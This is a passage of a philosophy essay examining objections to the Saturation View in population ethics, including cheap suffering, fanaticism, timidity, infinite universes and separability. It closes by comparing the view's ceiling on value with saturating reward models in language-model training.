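The Saturation View blocks the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion at the step that equalises welfare. On this view, adding barely good experiences to an excellent world makes it slightly better, if everything else stays the same. In this respect the theory is closer to the total view than to Chappell's suggestion that such additions can make a world worse. Equalising welfare at a higher average is also an improvement, provided that the types of experience don't change. But some excellent types have no barely good form, so equalising to a world of only barely good experiences would reduce variety, and the principle wouldn't apply.

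The theory avoids fanaticism because its total value is bounded, and it also has an answer to a more gradual argument for accepting small chances of huge payoffs. Forethought starts with a guaranteed good outcome and offers to trade it for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare, with nothing otherwise. That seems a good trade. Each further trade multiplies the welfare by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10 billion trillion. Each trade looked as good as the one before, so stopping at any point seems arbitrary.

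On the Saturation View, the trades don't stay equally good. Suppose all the welfare in the two-region example goes into one region, starting with a guaranteed 1 unit.

| Offer | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 unit for certain | 0.632 |
| 10 units with a probability of 99.9% | 0.999 |
| 100 units with a probability of 99.8% | 0.998 |

Under this theory, the first trade is worth taking and the second is not, because 10 units of welfare already light up nearly all of the region, and another 90 would add too little to justify the extra risk. If the new welfare could go into a region that was still dark, the second trade would be worth taking too. The stopping point depends on how much of the landscape is still dark.

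## Does a ceiling on value stop a theory from telling good worlds from bad ones?

In a finite world, the Saturation View always counts more joy as better and more suffering as worse, because its curve never stops rising. But the curve flattens, so some of these differences become so tiny that almost anything else at stake can outweigh them. The main objections to the theory start from this, and the two-region example shows how they work. In this example, each region can add or subtract at most 1, and w units of welfare in a region are worth 1 − exp(−w).

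### Suffering that costs almost nothing

Suppose a region already contains 10 units of suffering. The first unit lowered the world's value by 0.63, but an eleventh lowers it by only exp(−10) − exp(−11), or about 0.00003. A trivial new pleasure of 0.001 units in an empty region adds about 0.001, so adding both makes the world better. This would be true even if a billion units of suffering were added instead of one, because all further suffering in that region can lower the world's value by at most 0.000045. Forethought calls this "cheap suffering", and MacAskill sees it as the main problem with letting suffering saturate.

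A commenter on Forethought's summary of the theory objects that torture is no less bad for the victim just because similar torture has already happened. This is compatible with the theory, in which the victim's welfare is as low as ever and only its effect on the value of the world shrinks. But that value is meant to guide which outcome we prefer, so the objection stands.

The flat part of the curve also distorts the value of relieving suffering. Reducing the suffering from 10 units to 5 adds only 0.007, while removing the last 5 adds 0.993, so helping only half the victims would add almost no value.

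How soon this happens depends on the curve. With x / (x + 1), the function in Forethought's toy model, the eleventh unit still subtracts 0.0076, and the trade for the trivial pleasure becomes worthwhile only once the region contains 31 units. With the nearly straight curve that MacAskill suggests and an astronomically large limit on badness, extra suffering would count for very little only among astronomical numbers of near-copies, where he thinks intuitions may be unreliable. He accepts that the problem would remain in principle.

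He also argues that every theory with a lower limit has this problem if people choose by expected value. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty and that it already contains enormous suffering. They can take an act that would add one barely good life if the universe is empty, or a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. If the universe with suffering is close enough to the limit, the trillion lives lower its value by less than the one good life raises the value of the empty universe, so the act has a positive expected value. Redesigning the theory while keeping a lower limit therefore won't remove the problem. The argument doesn't make the conclusion easier to accept, and someone could take it as a reason to reject lower limits altogether.

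### What if suffering has no limit?

One alternative is to let the value of good experiences level off but add up suffering without limit. Tiny chances of enormous suffering would then determine almost every choice. If each unit of suffering lowers a world's value by 1, a one-in-a-million chance of 3 million units lowers its expected value by 3, which is more than the two-region world can be worth at its best.

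Forethought gives a more extreme case, in which the theory implies that a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering would be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss that came with a minuscule chance of a vast number of barely bad lives. This brings back the fanaticism the theory was meant to avoid.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that a limit on how much suffering can count could make a billion tortured lives count the same as a trillion, while having no limit lets tiny probabilities of immense suffering swamp every calculation. Those are the only two options, but the first problem arises only near the limit. If the total stays almost proportional to the number of lives up to trillions of trillions, a trillion tortured lives count for almost 1,000 times as much as a billion.

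The limit for suffering could also be larger than the limit for happiness. If each of two regions could subtract up to 10 but add only 1, no amount of happiness could make up for suffering that subtracted 3, because the two regions together could add at most 2. MacAskill isn't sure whether this is a problem or a desirable result.

Some critics also reject the idea that varied tortures are worse than the same torture repeated. MacAskill weakly thinks they are worse, but in his replies to comments on Forethought's draft he offers a version of the theory with many types of good experience and only one type of bad. This removes the extra penalty for variety, but all suffering then shares one limit. Once a world was near that limit, adding a new kind of torture would lower its value as little as adding another copy of an old one.

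### When the universe is already full

The total view has trouble with a universe that contains infinitely many lives. Adding welfare to an infinite total leaves it infinite, so on this view ending world hunger and causing a famine lead to equally good worlds. If the universe also contains infinite suffering, the total is undefined. On the Saturation View, every world has a finite value.

| World | Total welfare | Value in the two-region example |
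|---|---|---|
| Endless joy in region 1 | Infinite | 1 |
| Endless joy in region 1 and 1 unit in region 2 | Infinite | 1.632 |
| Endless joy and endless suffering in region 1 | Undefined | 0 |
| Endless experiences at level 1 in region 1 | Infinite | 1 |
| Endless experiences at level 2 in region 1 | Infinite | 1 |

The tie in the last two rows is awkward because MacAskill criticizes the total view for being unable to rank endless lives at level 2 above endless lives at level 1. The simplest version of his own theory can't do so either when the types are the same, because both populations fill the region completely.

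A commenter on MacAskill's replies to critics of Forethought's draft takes this further. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every possible type of experience presumably occurs infinitely often. Every region is then full, and nothing anyone does can change the value of the world. The draft acknowledges that this may be our situation. Such a world could be worth exactly 0 rather than the maximum if every kind of suffering also occurs infinitely often and has the same limits as joy, because the two would cancel.

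Forethought considers accepting this result, but MacAskill leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small values. If a region already has an infinite intensity ω, one more unit under the function x / (x + 1) adds

1 / ((ω + 1)(ω + 2))

This is infinitely small but greater than zero, so helping someone makes the world better again.

Some comparisons between hyperreal numbers depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice, the choice of ultrafilter. MacAskill argues that this is a minor problem for his theory because it affects only comparisons between worlds with the same ordinary value. But in a full universe, every choice people face is between worlds with the same ordinary value. More joy in a given region would still be better under any ultrafilter, but whether joy in one region outweighs joy in another could depend on which ultrafilter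 is chosen.

A more practical reply uses only expected value. Nobody knows that the universe is full. If an act matters in a universe with room left and makes no difference, or an infinitely small one, in a full universe, only the first possibility affects the decision, so people can choose as if there were room. This preserves practical reasoning, but it still implies that a famine in a full universe would make things worse by nothing or by an infinitely small amount.

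Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that many ways of extending the total view to infinite universes let people reason as if only the finite part they can affect existed. The Saturation View doesn't allow this, because under that view the value of an experience depends on what exists elsewhere.

Those extensions have their own problems. One compares worlds by adding up the welfare inside an ever-larger region of space. Forethought objects that, under this method, moving infinitely many happy planets an inch closer together could make up for any finite number of miserable ones, because the move raises the density of welfare. The Saturation View doesn't have this problem, because the value it assigns to a world doesn't depend on where experiences are in space and time.

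### When distant lives change the answer

A theory is separable if lives that will exist whatever we choose never affect which choice is better. The total view is separable, but the Saturation View isn't. On the Saturation View, whether it is better to create 1 unit of joy in region 1 or 0.9 units in region 2 can depend on whether people in a distant galaxy already have experiences in region 1.

| Distant joy in region 1 | Gain from 1 unit in region 1 | Gain from 0.9 units in region 2 |
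|---|---|---|
| None | 0.632 | 0.593 |
| 2 units | 0.086 | 0.593 |
| 10 units | 0.00003 | 0.593 |

The distant lives reverse the answer, although the choice doesn't affect them and the person choosing may know nothing about them.

Forethought replies that anyone who values variety has to accept this to some extent, because whether a life adds variety depends on which other lives exist. MacAskill also argues that the effect is limited. He expects each experience to reach only a tiny part of the landscape, so ancient Egyptians or aliens would matter much to our choices only if they had a great many experiences closely resembling the ones we could create. He compares the total view to Newtonian mechanics, which works well in normal situations and fails in unusual ones.

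The commenter on Forethought's summary who raised the victim's perspective finds this less reassuring, because the Repugnant Conclusion also needs an enormous population, and MacAskill counts it against the total view. If unusual cases with huge numbers are fair evidence against that view, they are also fair evidence against a theory with a ceiling on value.

The number of distant lives therefore matters. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with fewer than 10^10 humans alive today. They assume that 100 billion wild mammals are alive at any time and that a tenth of them die each year, and they consider both figures conservative. Including all vertebrates over 500 million years raises the estimate to 5 × 10^20. Distant civilisations could add far more, but that is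 speculative.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that such a large background changes how some theories with a ceiling behave. Their result covers the views of Hurka and Ng, on which extra lives count for less as the population grows. Suppose N background lives have an average welfare of c, and someone adds n lives with an average of x. If N is enormous, the factor for population size is already at its limit, so only the average matters. The new average is

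(Nc + nx) / (N + n) = c + n(x − c) / (N + n)

When N is much larger than n, the gain is close to n(x − c) / N. Doubling the number of new lives then roughly doubles the gain, so the ceiling no longer makes extra lives count for less. The theory behaves like a critical-level view, on which each life adds its welfare minus a fixed level, here c.

This can bring back the Repugnant Conclusion. Tarsney and Thomas think the average welfare of past animals is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative, since most of them were small and died young. If c is zero or below, adding enough barely good lives will be better than adding any given number of excellent ones, provided the background is large enough compared with both groups.

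The theorem doesn't cover the Saturation View, because it applies to theories on which value depends only on how many lives there are at each level of welfare. But a similar calculation works for small changes. The gain from a little extra joy is roughly its amount times the slope of the curve, which is 1 in an empty region and 0.000045 in a region with 10 units. The value of small changes is then roughly a weighted sum, with weights that depend on distant lives. Past animals may have left the regions of distinctively human experience empty, but distant civilisations like ours would have at least partly filled them.

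Counting only the lives in our causal future might fix both this problem and that of the full universe. Tarsney and Thomas call this a causal domain restriction, a term they take from Nick Bostrom. They object that it means abandoning the idea of making the whole world better, and that it can bring people with the same values into conflict.

In their example, Agent A chooses between one person at welfare level 0 who lives now and one person at level −1 who lives later. Agent B then chooses between adding three later people at level 5 and one at level 6. Each agent wants the highest average welfare from their own time onwards. If A picks the person at 0, B no longer counts that person and picks the one at 6, which gives A an average of 3. If A picks the person at −1, B picks the three at 5, which gives A an average of 3.5. So A picks the person at −1, even though both agents would prefer the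 person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

Under the Saturation View, the restriction would also remove past copies from the calculation, but MacAskill thinks they should count. He finds it natural to think that if trillions of replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, creating a new form of life would be more valuable than adding another replica.

Distant lives can also affect who should receive help. One reader objected that, under the theory, extra resources in a world of a billion equal, fairly good lives should go to making one person a tycoon, because that kind of life is missing. In his replies to critics of Forethought's draft, MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but only if the money changes the kind of life the person leads, since welfare isn't part of an experience's type. If the types stay the same, greater inequality never makes the world better.

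### Refusing good gambles

Suppose each region contains 10 units of joy, so the world is worth 1.99991. A gamble offers a 99.9% chance of a million times as much joy and a 0.1% chance of losing everything. Because value is capped at 2, the gamble's expected value is at most 0.999 × 2 = 1.998. This is less than the world is already worth, so anyone who follows the theory should refuse. No prize could justify more than about a 1 in 22,000 chance of losing everything, a feature philosophers call timidity.

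If suffering has the same limits, the curve has the opposite effect near the bottom. Suppose each region contains 10 units of suffering and no joy, so the world is worth −1.99991. A gamble with a 0.1% chance of ending all the suffering and a 99.9% chance of making it ten times worse has an expected value of about −1.998. That is slightly higher, so the theory ranks the gamble above leaving the world as it is, even though the gamble will almost certainly make things far worse. This may be harder to accept than the refusal near the top.

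Forethought defends the refusal with the same argument it gives for stopping partway through the series of ever-riskier trades, which is that near the ceiling, more joy mostly means more near-copies of existing experiences. Others may reply that those near-copies would be the experiences of people with wonderful lives.

The same feature conflicts with a principle from Gustaf Arrhenius's work in population ethics. On this principle, some fixed, large enough benefit outweighs a fixed small worsening for someone badly off, regardless of what else exists. On the Saturation View, all further joy in a region that already has 10 units adds less than 0.00005 in value, while 0.01 units of a new kind of suffering subtract about 0.01. MacAskill keeps a weaker principle, which applies only when the benefit goes to a region with enough room for value to increase. Giving up the stronger principle isn't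 clearly a loss, because that principle would let more of an abundant pleasure justify a new kind of harm.

It is hard to avoid timidity without accepting something else that seems wrong. Someone offered the series of trades that each multiply welfare by ten at a 0.1% risk can accept them all, which is fanaticism, or refuse one. The other options are to deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement, or to change how probabilities count. MacAskill notes in Forethought's summary that fanaticism depends on the standard axioms for choosing between gambles, or something close to them, but he finds alternatives such as discounting small probabilities very unsatisfying.

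### How far does the comparison with reward models hold?

The curve for a reward that levels off has almost the same shape as the curve for a region that fills up. At 10 units, the slope of 1 − exp(−w) is 0.000045. The sigmoid in Preference as Reward has the same slope, to two significant figures, at 10 points above the reference answer. In both cases, an improvement near the top hardly changes the output.

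Preference as Reward also has a floor, which corresponds to a limit on how bad suffering can be. The log-sigmoid reward has no floor, so it is like a theory that limits only the value of good experiences.

However, the two ceilings mean different things. When a reward model gives a harmful answer the top score, the score is a mistake, which a developer can find with blind labels and planted errors. The low value that the Saturation View gives to another near-copy of a blissful experience is a claim about what is good, and it would still hold for someone who knew everything about that experience. People can test this claim only against their judgements about particular cases, because there is no gold reward.

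This difference is smaller than it looks, because MacAskill shaped the landscape to fit such judgements, much as developers fit a reward model to people's choices. Cosmos Institute objects that a function calibrated to a theorist's intuitions will give the results the theorist wants. A commenter on Forethought's summary makes a similar complaint about low-welfare confinement, the assumption that barely good experiences can't fill the landscape, and finds it equally plausible that barely good lives are more varied than excellent ones. If the intuitions behind the theory are wrong, or don't extend to worlds unlike any we know, its ceiling could be wrong too.

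The theory also has the advantage of exact values, so in a finite world it always ranks 11 units of suffering below 10. A learned scorer's values are rounded and often noisy. In bfloat16, a number format common in language-model training, 1 − exp(−w) rounds to exactly 1 whether w is 7 units or 70.

Exact values preserve the order of outcomes, but they still let a trivial pleasure outweigh added suffering. Multiplying every value by 1,000 wouldn't change this, because the eleventh unit of suffering would still lower the value by less than the trivial pleasure raises it. In a reward model, small gaps between scores may be an accident of scale that a developer can correct. In the theory, the relative sizes of the gaps determine which trade-offs are worth making, so correcting them would mean changing the theory. In a full, infinite universe, the simplest version of the theory also loses the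 order, like a scorer that gives everything the top mark.

Finally, the theory has a separate ceiling for each region, so when one region is full, the others become more attractive by comparison. A reward model that scores each answer on its own gives five copies of the best answer as much reward as five different answers of the same quality. That is closer to the total view, which ranks copies and equally good alternatives equally.

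A developer could copy the theory's approach by scoring answers as a group and giving less credit to near-copies. But variety among answers to one question may have no value of its own. For example, both models did worse with Yang and colleagues' added diversity score than with ordinary GRPO. A learned scorer could also give a harmful answer extra credit for being unusual. The Saturation View rules this out for suffering, since a new kind of suffering can only lower the value of the world.
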